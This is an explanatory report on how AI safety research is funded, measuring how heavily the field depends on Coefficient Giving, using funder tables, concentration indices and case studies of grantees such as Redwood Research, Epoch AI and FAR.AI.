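# Funding concentration and resilience to funding shocks in AI safety research

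## Who pays for AI safety research and how the money moves

AI safety research aims to reduce severe harms from advanced AI. Technical researchers try to build systems that reliably do what their developers intend (alignment) and to limit the damage when a system does not (control). Governance researchers work on laws, standards and institutions. AI companies pay for their own safety teams, and governments pay for some institutes and grants. Most other people in the field work at nonprofits and universities that sell little or nothing, so their salaries depend on grants. A handful of rich people have supplied most of the grant money.

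The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, an American organisation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It has directed about $7 billion to causes of all kinds since 2014, according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). Nearly all of that came from the fortune that Dustin Moskovitz made as a co-founder of Facebook and now gives away with his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz and Tuna are the source of wealth, Coefficient is the grantmaker because its staff choose the grants, and the recipients are the grantees.

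### One dollar's route

In November 2025, Coefficient awarded about $36.6 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control, according to TNW.

The money starts in the Moskovitz–Tuna fortune. The couple can keep it, give it to their own foundation, Good Ventures, or put it into a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a public charity. A donor to such a fund takes the tax deduction and gives up legal ownership when the money goes in. After that, the donor or an adviser such as Coefficient can only recommend grants, and the charity decides whether to make them. Moskovitz and Tuna also have a say at Coefficient. Most of its staff work for two legal entities, each with a four-member board, and according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, Tuna chairs both boards and Moskovitz sits on both.

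Each grant at Coefficient Giving needs an internal advocate, the grant investigator. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes the usual sequence. The investigator talks to a possible grantee and writes a short case for senior colleagues, who can reject the proposal at that stage. If they agree to continue, the investigation typically lasts one to three months (four to six for complex and multi-year grants) and takes about 20 hours of the grantee's time. The investigator then asks senior staff for "conditional approval", and they usually decide within two weeks.

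Coefficient Giving substantially reduced the number of sign-offs its grants need in 2026. A typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator, according to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), so fewer people can block it. Coefficient's staff approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who is setting up an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation.

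Coefficient generally sends a formal recommendation to a payer instead of paying the grant itself. The payer may be the Good Ventures Foundation, Coefficient's own public charity, or an organization that hosts donor-advised funds, such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The payer does its own legal checks and can refuse, so the grantee has no legal guarantee of funding until the payer agrees. In practice, payers have funded over 99.5% of the grants that Coefficient conditionally approved, and in most of the exceptions the grantee had asked for a cancellation or delay. The wait can still be a problem for a group that is short of cash. In 2024 the median time from approval to payment was 22 days for an American nonprofit, 50 for an American university, and 76 for a university elsewhere.

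Redwood's managers now have the dollar and can spend it on a researcher, computing or rent, within the terms of the grant. As the grant nears its end, Coefficient investigates again and decides whether to renew it. Nearly every approved grant gets paid, so a grantee's uncertainty is mostly about whether a grant will be approved and later renewed.

### What a grant lets a grantee count on

The amount a funder has agreed to give can be much larger than the amount it has paid. Coefficient, for example, has committed $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation that has no other funder for now. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides this into a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs.

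Grant paperwork also uses "committed" in a different sense, for money that the grantee has spent or contracted to spend. A purchase order is enough, according to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*. Most awards have a termination date, and a grantee with a restricted grant, meaning one tied to a particular project, must return any money it has not spent or committed by then, unless it gets an extension. A grantee can move unrestricted money, which funders call general support, from one team to another, or save it.

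That affects runway, the time a grantee can keep operating on the money it already holds. An organisation with $3 million in the bank that spends $250,000 a month has a year of runway if it can use the whole balance. If $1 million of that is unspent money from a restricted project that has just finished, and must be returned, the runway is eight months.

Funders can also make grants longer. Staff on a one-year grant start preparing for the next renewal almost as soon as the money arrives. Coefficient's latest renewal for Epoch AI, which gathers data on AI progress, is $68 million over three years, and Coefficient's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood. Grants like these let managers offer jobs that will outlast the next funding decision, but they also mean that much more depends on the eventual renewal.

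Some grantees also regrant, passing part of their money on to others. Resolution's base grant includes a small budget for this. Regranting lets someone new choose whom to fund, which may help an applicant the original funder turned down, but the money still comes from the same source. It also makes total funding hard to calculate, because the same dollar can easily be counted twice.

### The other funders

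Tuna and Moskovitz always meant Coefficient to serve other donors too. Tuna told Stanford PACS, the university's centre on philanthropy and civil society, that the couple worked with the charity evaluator GiveWell, instead of hiring their own foundation staff, to build research and grant recommendations that any donor could use. Coefficient directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

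Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors, who give through their own foundations or donor-advised funds. It also makes grants from funds it runs. One of these, a private fund for AI work, supported 18 organisations in its first nine months, according to Longview's *Frontier AI Fund*.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who is the only funder. Twelve evaluators advised him in 2025 (SFF, *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025), and the round was expected to distribute $34.92 million (SFF, *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*, 2025). For 2026, SFF estimated $20–40 million.

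Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, makes grants and also invests for profit. In 2026 it joined a call for proposals, worth around $10 million, on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* describes the call. Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Wendy Schmidt and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, mostly funds academic research.

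Several funders specialise in fast or small grants. The investor JueYan Zhang founded the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) in 2023 to pool donors' money and fill urgent gaps. Manifund runs a website where applicants post their proposals publicly and "regrantors" each decide independently which ones to fund from their own budgets. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gives mainly to individuals and new projects, and its AI safety grants totalled about $4 million in 2024, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. Lightcone Commons, a platform that completed its first round in 2026, lets funders split the cost of projects they all like. Funders commit nothing in advance and can leave at any time.

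The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, could soon matter more than any of these funders except Coefficient. TNW reported that the foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, but AI safety will get only part of that because the total covers all its causes, including disease prevention.

### How much the money has grown

In 2014 two organisations did almost all AI safety work, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. Together they spent $1.75 million, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). By 2016 more than 50 organisations had some AI safety programme. The next estimate, for 2019, comes from *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to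 find the ways of giving that do the most good, and many early AI safety donors belonged to it. The most recent figures are Coefficient's own.

| Year | Amount | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Spending across the field | AI Impacts |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | Spending across the field, company teams included | AI Impacts |
| 2017 | $10.5 million | Forecast on the same basis | AI Impacts |
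| 2019 | $40 million | Yearly giving by effective altruist donors | 80,000 Hours |
| 2024 | $168 million | Commitments by Coefficient alone | Coefficient Giving |
| 2025 | $351 million | Commitments by Coefficient alone | Coefficient Giving |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion (expected) | Commitments by Coefficient alone | Coefficient Giving |

Other writers often put the 2017 figure at about $9 million. The difference may come largely from a rationality-training organisation, for which AI Impacts assumed $1 million in one chart and nothing elsewhere. Either way, the estimate was a very loose guess made in February 2017.

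The rows measure different things, so the hundredfold difference between the 2017 row and the last row is not a reliable measure of growth. AI Impacts tried to count money when researchers spent it, and included safety teams at companies such as Google DeepMind at a rough $300,000 per researcher. 80,000 Hours left the companies out. It averaged Open Philanthropy's grants over 2017–2019, added a guess for other donors in the movement, and called the results "extremely rough". Coefficient's totals cover only its own work on technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people), and count money when Coefficient commits it. Coefficient's method would therefore put all of Epoch's $68 million in a single year, while AI Impacts would have spread it over three.

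Funding totals for the same year vary with what is counted. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* put funding for the entire field at $111.2 million in 2024, which is less than Coefficient Giving alone reports committing. Coefficient also reports that funding from its technical safety team, a narrower category, rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

The last three rows do form a consistent series, in which commitments doubled in 2025 and are on course to nearly triple in 2026. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. Its reasons for giving more include the possibility that transformative AI may arrive soon and the expectation that a wave of new donors is coming, and it wants organisations to have grown enough to use those donors' money well. Grantees are therefore hiring partly in anticipation of money that nobody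 has yet promised them.

### Three kinds of funding shock

A funding shock is a sudden, large change in the money available. The damage it does depends a good deal on where in the funding chain it starts.

A funder can fail, as the FTX Future Fund did in November 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. Commitments then go unpaid, and the bankrupt donor's estate may also demand the return of grants already paid, which lawyers call a clawback. Failure is the only one of these shocks that regularly threatens both promised and past grants.

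A funder that still has money may decide to spend it on something else. Grantees normally keep what they have and lose the renewal, so their time to adapt depends on how long their existing money lasts. A considerate funder also gives notice. When Longview closed its public fund for emerging risks in 2026, it stopped taking new donations but planned a final grant round for gifts already on their way, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*. That fund had granted only about $3.5 million in four years, so the same decision by Coefficient would have a much larger effect.

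A funder can also lose wealth. It still exists and likes the work, but has less to give. (If the loss is steep enough, the funder fails outright, so the line between the two cases is blurry.) In October 2026, Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, asked people in the field how likely it was that Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading AI companies would lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years (Chen 2026, *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*). One respondent passed on an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn, Moskovitz and the newer donors from the AI companies hold much of their wealth in AI. If so, one bad year in the stock market could cut the budgets of several funders at once, including those a grantee would otherwise turn to.

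## How concentrated the funding is

A funding shock does more damage when the affected funder was supplying most of the money. The simplest measure of this concentration is the largest funder's share of total funding, but it doesn't show how the remaining money is divided. If the largest funder gives 60%, the other 40% could come from one other funder or from forty small ones.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which economists use to measure how concentrated a market is, takes the other funders into account. It is the sum of the squared shares:

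HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The HHI is 1 with a single funder and 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 with four equal funders. It is 0.52 when two funders split the funding 60/40, and about 0.36 when one funder provides 60% and forty others provide 1% each.

Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the effective number of funders, which is the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same HHI. It is 1.9 for the 60/40 split and 2.7 for the field with forty small funders. Very small funders hardly affect this number because their squared shares add little to the HHI.

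### The figures for 2025 and 2026

The most complete public list of funders is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide for people who want to raise or give money. The shares below are calculated from the 1 November 2026 edition, which covers 13 funders. The bulletin describes many of its numbers as best guesses.

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($m) | Share | Expected in 2026 ($m) | Share |
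|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72.2% | 1,000 | 54.0% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13.5% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 10.6% | 200 | 10.8% |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 5.3% | 100 | 5.4% |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | – | 100 | 5.4% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6.2% | 64 | 3.5% |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2.4% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 2.6% | 40 | 2.2% |
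| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 1.8% | 20 | 1.1% |
| BlueDot Impact | about 0 | 0% | 11 | 0.6% |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | – | 10 | 0.5% |
| Manifund | 6 | 1.1% | 8 | 0.4% |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 0.2% | 4 | 0.2% |
| **Total** | **566** | | **1,852** | |

BlueDot Impact is a training organisation that began making grants on a large scale in 2026. The GTR AI Safety Fund spends money from the German investor Jan Beckers, who committed €50 million over three to seven years in September 2026. The Transformative AI Fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026, so its 2025 figure is the old fund's.

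The HHI for 2025 is 0.54 (0.722² + 0.106² + 0.062² + 0.053² + …), of which Coefficient's squared share contributes 0.52. This gives 1.8 effective funders, although eight funders gave money. For 2026, the HHI falls to 0.33 and the number of effective funders rises to 3.0.

So the field looks much less concentrated in 2026. But the funding that would be lost if Coefficient left has more than doubled, from $409 million to $1 billion. To replace it in 2025, the other funders would have had to multiply their combined giving of $157 million by 3.6. On the 2026 figures, they would have to slightly more than double their giving. That would be easier, but a group of separate funders still could not do it quickly.

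### How much of the 2026 improvement is real

The 2026 column consists largely of plans, and the softest numbers belong to the funders that seem to be catching up with Coefficient.

The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate. In June 2026 the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a programme that also covers biological and cyber defence and AI's effects on young people. By 1 November it had not published a list of those grants. Longview's $200 million was a target on a recruitment page that Longview has since taken down. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) had instead extrapolated about $350 million from a running total on Longview's website. Macroscopic's $100 million is the most it plans to give across all its causes, including animal welfare.

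The whole improvement would disappear if the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing to AI safety and Longview and Macroscopic gave the same as in 2025. Coefficient's share would then be 72% again.

| Assumption | Coefficient's share | HHI | Effective funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, bulletin's figures | 72% | 0.54 | 1.8 |
| 2026, bulletin's figures | 54% | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| 2026, OpenAI Foundation at $130m and Longview at $100m | 61% | 0.40 | 2.5 |
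| 2026, OpenAI Foundation at zero | 62% | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| 2026, OpenAI Foundation at zero, Longview and Macroscopic as in 2025 | 72% | 0.53 | 1.9 |

The last row is too pessimistic. The OpenAI Foundation had reportedly paid out nearly $200 million across all its causes by late September, and some forecasts for other funders have proved too low. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expected to distribute $14–28 million in its main 2026 round but recommended $63 million. But Coefficient's forecast is also a minimum, since it expects to commit *over* $1 billion. A share of around 60% is probably a better guess for 2026 than 54%.

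The 2025 column is also incomplete, because it leaves out Astralis, a foundation that pools money from more than a dozen donors and gave over $30 million in its first 18 months. If it gave $20 million of that in 2025, Coefficient's share for the year would be 70%.

### Counting the same dollar twice

Some money appears in more than one row. The Long-Term Future Fund had about $3.7 million left when it closed. Its managers set aside roughly $2.8 million for existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and used the rest to start the Transformative AI Fund. Manifund bases its $4 million figure for the new fund on that $3.7 million, so the part that went through Lightcone is also counted in Lightcone's $45 million. BlueDot's grants also overlap with Coefficient's, because Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million in 2025 for three years of general support.

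None of this changes the estimated concentration much. Deleting Lightcone, BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund from the 2026 column raises Coefficient's share only from 54% to 56%, even though it removes far more than the real overlap.

A bigger complication is that the table lists grantmakers, which may be spending someone else's money. Jaan Tallinn was SFF's only funder until 2026, when Dustin Moskovitz joined the main round. Moskovitz is paying $29 million of that round and Tallinn $34 million. Moskovitz also planned to put about $5 million into Lightcone's first round. Adding Moskovitz's $29 million and $5 million to Coefficient's $1 billion gives $1,034 million, or 56% of the total.

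But donors other than Moskovitz and Cari Tuna supplied about a fifth of the money Coefficient directed across all causes in 2025. If the same were true of its AI safety grants in 2026, the couple's share would be about 45%. That fraction may not carry over, so the field could depend somewhat less or slightly more on the couple's fortune than on Coefficient. A change of strategy at Coefficient would put the full 54% at risk, while a fall in the couple's wealth would directly affect only their own money, including their money at SFF and Lightcone.

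### Commitments and payments

The bulletin's column headings refer to money "donated", but Coefficient's expected $1 billion is in commitments. The difference matters more as grants get longer. If only one year's portion of Coefficient's latest grants to Epoch AI (three years) and Redwood Research (two years) were counted, the 2026 figure would fall by about $80 million and Coefficient's share would drop from 54% to 52%.

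That correction isn't quite fair either, because it leaves out payments on grants from earlier years. But while commitments are growing this fast, a table of commitments will tend to overstate what Coefficient pays out that year. The size of this error is unknown for the other funders.

Funding promises are even less reliable. The Navigation Fund, technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. The money seems never to have arrived, and Manifund leaves the fund out of the table.

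### Why Coefficient has two totals for 2025

Coefficient Giving puts its 2025 commitments at $351 million. The bulletin listed about $400 million for the same year in its July edition and $409 million in its November edition.

Manifund's compiler got the $409 million by adding up two public lists of grants, $324.3 million from Coefficient's Navigating Transformative AI Fund and $85.0 million from its Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund. The second fund covers more than AI, so some of the $85 million probably went to other work. Coefficient describes its $351 million as covering technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, and doesn't mention policy. The $351 million may also include unpublished grants.

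The two totals therefore overlap without either containing the other, and the public information isn't enough to reconcile them exactly. The choice between them makes little difference. With $351 million, Coefficient's share for 2025 is 69%, the HHI is 0.50 and there are 2.0 effective funders. Using the AI fund's $324.3 million alone gives a share of 67%.

Unpublished grants could matter more in 2026. By November, the AI fund's public list showed 75 grants for the year, worth $240.6 million. It did not include the $160 million for Resolution, the $70 million or more for Redwood, or the $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's planned institute. Those three grants are worth about as much as all 75 on the list, so anyone who measured Coefficient's 2026 giving from its database would have missed at least about half of it.

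The public lists also change after publication. The 2025 total for Coefficient's catastrophic-risk fund fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks in autumn 2026, apparently because staff had re-dated or reclassified some grants.

### Can a bigger database do better?

In August 2026 Manifund launched Trace, a database of grants compiled from funders' websites, tax filings and recipients' disclosures. According to *Announcing Trace*, it covered $2.8 billion in AI safety funding from more than 700 funders at launch. By November it covered $3.5 billion from more than 800.

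The number of funders in Trace is a poor measure of concentration because hundreds of small donors add almost nothing to the effective number of funders. Trace's totals also include a good deal of guesswork. AI assigns most of the labels used to decide which grants count as AI safety, and Manifund warns that these labels may be wrong. Where a funder doesn't report its giving, the compilers enter a rough estimate. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Trace records $47 million in total but itemises only 9% of it.

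Some grants are private by design. According to Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, it sends reports on its private funds only to donors, which lets it support confidential projects. Its yearly total can still go into the bulletin's table, but outsiders can't work out how much each grantee depends on Longview.

The measures above are therefore good enough to show that one funder gives more than all the others combined in 2025, and probably in 2026, but not to track small changes from one year to the next.

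### Adding governments and companies

The bulletin leaves out public money and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Including either would reduce Coefficient's share, but the available figures can't be combined into a usable total. Some cover several years or aren't in cash. Nvidia, for example, has committed computing "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Adding others would count some money twice. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a pool of over £27 million, mixes public money with contributions from companies and from two funders already in the table. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million to the pool, according to its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

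Spending inside the companies is the largest unknown. Estimates depend on which staff count as safety researchers and whether the computing they use is included. Since the total is so uncertain, seeing how Coefficient's share would change under different assumptions is more useful than a single estimate.

| Yearly public and company spending added | Coefficient's share, 2025 | Coefficient's share, 2026 |
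|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 54% |
| $100 million | 61% | 51% |
| $250 million | 50% | 48% |
| $500 million | 38% | 43% |
| $1 billion | 26% | 35% |

An extra $250 million from other funders in 2025 would have brought Coefficient's share down to half. If a safety researcher at an AI company costs $1 million a year, including computing and overheads (an assumption that could easily be too low), 250 researchers would cost that much. It is therefore quite possible that Coefficient pays for less than half of all AI safety research, broadly defined.

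This broader share is the right measure of who shapes the field as a whole, but it is less useful for judging the effects of a funding shock. A company's spending on its own staff does not help a nonprofit that has lost its main grant, although the company might hire some of the people who have to leave. The figures of 72% and roughly 60% better reflect the risk to groups that depend on grants.

### How much one organisation depends on one funder

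Even those figures are averages, so they don't show how much each organisation depends on one funder. A field with ten equal funders would still be fragile if each funded a different set of organisations, because every grantee would depend on a single funder. A field with one dominant funder could be less fragile if that funder covered only part of each grantee's budget.

Funding sources also look more varied to someone who needs a small grant. In 2025 Coefficient's two funds made 232 grants. SFF and Manifund together funded the same number (88 and 144) with a tenth of the money. By November 2026 BlueDot had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, many for a few thousand dollars. Some of this variety is superficial, since Coefficient is one of BlueDot's main backers and has handed it a programme of grants for people changing careers. Organisations that need tens of millions of dollars have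 far fewer potential funders.

Resolution is the extreme case, with an effective number of funders of 1, because only Coefficient funds it so far. It hopes to raise money from several sources once it has shown that partly automated alignment research works. Its founding team came from the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus, an alignment research group, and more researchers from both have since joined. Those who left the institute have moved from government to philanthropic funding, which makes the field slightly more dependent on Coefficient.

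Nearly all of Epoch AI's donated money comes from one of its many donors, Coefficient. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more, with dates. Coefficient's donations since June 2022 total $47.8 million, or 96% of the $50.1 million for which the page gives amounts. This is equivalent to about 1.1 effective funders. Coefficient's share was 86% in 2025, when several individuals gave, and rose to 98% in 2026.

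The largest entry on Epoch's list is $22.7 million from October 2026, almost exactly a third of Coefficient's three-year, $68 million grant. It looks like the first yearly instalment, so Epoch probably records money as it arrives.

Epoch AI also earns consulting fees from clients such as Google DeepMind and the EU AI Office, so Coefficient's share of Epoch's total income must be lower than 96%. Epoch doesn't publish the amounts of these fees, but it reports that most of its funding comes from grants and donations. Even if consulting brought in nearly half of Epoch's income, Coefficient would still supply close to half.

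Epoch's US tax returns are little help in checking this. The return it signed in November 2025, republished on the site Civic Intelligence, is on Form 990-EZ, the short form for small organisations. A group with Epoch's donations would normally be too large to use that form, so most of the money presumably went through another legal entity in the year the return covers.

Redwood's returns contain much more, and they show why one year's income can mislead. The figures below come from ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*.

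| Year | Contributions received | Total spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $13.9 million | $2.3 million | $11.6 million |
| 2022 | $12.0 million | $12.8 million | $10.9 million |
| 2023 | $9.4 million | $12.6 million | $8.3 million |
| 2024 | $9,659 | $2.9 million | $6.5 million |

In 2024 Redwood reported only $9,659 in contributions and covered its spending from savings. That sum is too small for any funder's share of it to be meaningful, so the year-end balance is a much more useful measure. At the 2024 rate of spending, the balance of $6.5 million would have lasted a little over two years. An organisation with that much in reserve can depend heavily on one funder and still have time to find another.

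Identifying who supplied the earlier money requires matching the returns with other records. Open Philanthropy (Coefficient's former name) recommended four grants totalling $9.42 million to Redwood, then a new organisation. If Redwood booked them all in 2021, they made up 68% of that year's contributions. For 2022, Cause IQ, a database of nonprofit finances, lists $10.7 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, or 89% of that year's contributions. The foundation pays grants on behalf of many donors, including Coefficient's, and the record doesn't show who recommended this one.

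Redwood's dependence has since become clearer. In November 2025, Coefficient gave it a grant of about $36 million, more than the $35.3 million in total contributions Redwood had reported from 2021 to 2024. The two-year grant of 2026 is about twice as large. When asked whether safety organisations like Redwood would exist without philanthropy, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, replied that they "clearly would not" (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

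FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does technical safety research and runs workshops, appears to be the most diversified of the four. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces the commitments FAR.AI received during 2025 and names five principal supporters: Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and an AI industry fund. FAR.AI presents this mix as protection against changes in the funding environment. The announcement doesn't give amounts for individual funders, so the five contributions could be equal, or one funder could have provided most of the money.

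Tax filings don't show how much of FAR.AI's funding Coefficient recommended. Grantable's *Far Ai Inc* lists $15.4 million in grants to FAR.AI for 2025, of which $14.4 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust, which hosts donor-advised funds. The filing doesn't name the donor or adviser behind that grant. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, is listed separately with $0.7 million. Coefficient's share of the grants in these filings could therefore be anywhere from 4%, if it recommended none of the trust's money, to 98%, if it recommended all of it.

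FAR.AI has also limited one way of diversifying its funding. It charges AI developers for consulting, but it caps income from for-profit developers at 10% of its yearly revenue so that it can criticise their work freely, according to *We are committed to transparency*. Longterm Wiki's *Far Ai Inc* lists 2024 revenue of $24.3 million and spending of $8.6 million. The cap would therefore have been about $2.4 million, less than a third of that year's spending.

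## Why one funder dominates and what that does to research

Coefficient Giving became the largest funder of AI safety research partly because it started when few others were interested. The field's first money came from a small group of private donors, according to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. Many of its early ideas came from transhumanism, a movement that looks forward to a "post-human" future, and people debated them on mailing lists and a blog called LessWrong. Most foundations would probably have considered this an unusual place to look for grantees.

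Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, began making AI safety grants in 2015. Alexander Berger, now its chief executive, and Oehlsen recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that it didn't know which policies would reduce the risk, so it paid for academic research, new institutions and training, and gave grantees a lot of freedom. Berger, who worked on global health for most of his time there, admits in Coefficient's letter for 2025 that he initially thought his colleagues were overrating the AI work.

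Some of Coefficient's early grantees have grown much larger. In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a research training programme. MATS had five fellows in its first cohort and no permanent full-time staff. It now trains several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, which takes far more money than most of the field's other funders could provide. Coefficient's early grants therefore created organisations that now depend on large funders.

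### Why the lead has lasted

Early entry explains the concentration of funding in 2015 better than in 2026. Many rich people have now heard of the risks from AI, but many of them go to Coefficient Giving for advice. By October 2025, its partnerships team was advising over 20 individual donors who gave significant amounts to AI safety and security, according to its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025).

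A donor with little time can sensibly follow Coefficient's advice. Its staff have made hundreds of AI grants, followed the results, and seen private information about grantees. Each new grant adds to that knowledge, which makes the advice more attractive to the next donor. But when a donor follows the advice closely, the field gains another source of money while funding decisions still depend largely on Coefficient's judgement.

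Coefficient encourages other donors to fund projects that it can't. It believes it can typically point them to grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. Good Ventures turns down some projects that Coefficient's staff like, and some grantees need a different kind of donor. A conservative policy group, for instance, benefits from identifiably conservative funders. This estimate is hard to assess because Coefficient published no calculation with it and was recruiting donors at the time.

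### Too few people to judge grants

Money is no longer the only limit on Coefficient Giving's grantmaking. Expanding existing grantees and creating new ones both use "scarce grantmaker time", according to its March 2026 letter. Berger warned in the letter that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026. It is rising dramatically anyway, so staff time has limited it less than he feared, at least for large grants.

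Coefficient was still short of staff that spring. It told applicants that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and might direct more than $100 million. If it hired one fewer person, that money would usually go unspent for another year. It then extended the application deadline because too few people had applied.

A staff shortage could lead a funder to favour big organisations. Coefficient's technical safety team made more than 200 grants in 2025, at an average of a little under $0.8 million. At that average, someone giving away $30 million a year would have to complete about 38 grants, more than three a month. Redwood Research's latest grant was as large as about 90 average ones. It surely took longer to investigate than a typical grant, but far less than 90 times as long. A funder with more money than staff time therefore has a reason to give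 very large grants to organisations it already knows, and those grantees then become harder for anyone else to support.

Hiring more grantmakers is difficult because people who can judge technical research can usually also do it. Some of Coefficient's candidates could earn millions of dollars a year at AI companies and think safety work there would do about as much good. Junior staff can learn the job, and some of Coefficient's grantmakers joined straight from university, but they need experienced managers.

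The shortage also dates back to at least 2021, when all three of the people who had been making technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy left for other roles, according to *New roles on my team*. Co-founder Holden Karnofsky then handled the bigger grants while a colleague handled smaller ones. Ajeya Cotra took over in late 2022 and almost immediately had to spend all her time on emergency grants to people who had lost funding from FTX. The programme didn't return to something like normal until early 2023.

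Grantmakers also learn less from experience in AI safety than in other fields. A malaria funder can count cases before and after a grant. Campos and Schiff point out that some of the dangers AI safety researchers worry about may only appear in the future, which limits useful feedback on what works.

Some people doubt that judging grants is so hard. SFF uses temporary evaluators, and someone who has served as one asked Coefficient in 2026 why it couldn't give more to well-known groups that say they need money. Coefficient's staff replied that some of these groups want to limit their dependence on it, and that others could use more money but not well enough to meet its standard. They added that Coefficient may have funded a group too recently to look at it again, or that the group may be waiting in a queue. Its grantmakers also spend many hours on "active" grantmaking, in which they identify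 a missing project, find a founder and help set it up. That may well be the best use of their time, but it leaves existing grantees waiting even when Coefficient likes them and has the money.

### How dependence affects grantees

Resource dependence theory, a standard idea in research on organisations, holds that whoever controls money an organisation needs can influence what it does, even without giving orders. This influence is stronger when the money covers most of the budget, when the funder is free to withhold it, and when the organisation has few alternatives. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health* contrasts mental health charities that depend on government contracts and have little autonomy with the American Civil Liberties Union, which has much more freedom in how it uses its donors' money.

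A market with one dominant buyer is called a monopsony. An employer with this power can pay workers less because they have no other employer to turn to. AI safety fits this model imperfectly, because Coefficient wants its grantees to succeed and gains little by underpaying them, and many researchers could take jobs at AI companies. The bigger concern is that one funder's opinions determine which independent organisations and projects exist.

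Jack Lewars argued in July 2026 that a single programme officer's decision, made under uncertainty, can practically determine whether a grantee survives. Lewars runs Ultra Philanthropy, a firm that advises major donors, and manages a small fund of his own. He acknowledges a conflict of interest, since he could gain if donors spread their money more widely.

Coefficient's procedures give some evidence for this. Since the 2026 reform, fewer colleagues can block a grant, but an applicant still needs an investigator who supports it.

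Lewars has also been in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient would think of an idea. He works across several causes, so these may not have been AI safety groups, but AI safety groups have the same incentive. It is very hard to measure how often organisations drop ideas for this reason, because a project that nobody proposes is never rejected. Deferring to the funder will sometimes have stopped a bad idea, but Berger seems aware of the danger, since he warns his staff against assuming they have all the answers and treating grantees "almost like subcontractors".

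Lewars doubts that one organisation can handle both $100 million and $100,000 grants well, since they need different procedures. A new group with only a few months of funding left may need an answer before a large funder reviews its application. This problem is probably less serious in AI safety than in the other causes he discusses, because BlueDot Impact, Manifund and others specialise in small grants.

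Lewars tests for excessive concentration by asking whether another funder could become a grantee's majority funder if the main one left. Most large AI safety groups fail this test. Redwood's latest grant is at least $35 million a year and Epoch AI's is about $23 million. Replacing both would take about 92% of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, leaving little for its other grantees. Longview Philanthropy could replace one of these grants more easily if it does give $200 million this year. By Manifund's figures, Coefficient gave about seven times as much as Longview in 2025 and will give about five times as much in 2026, so Lewars somewhat overstates the gap when he says Coefficient gives at least ten times as much as almost every other AI safety funder.

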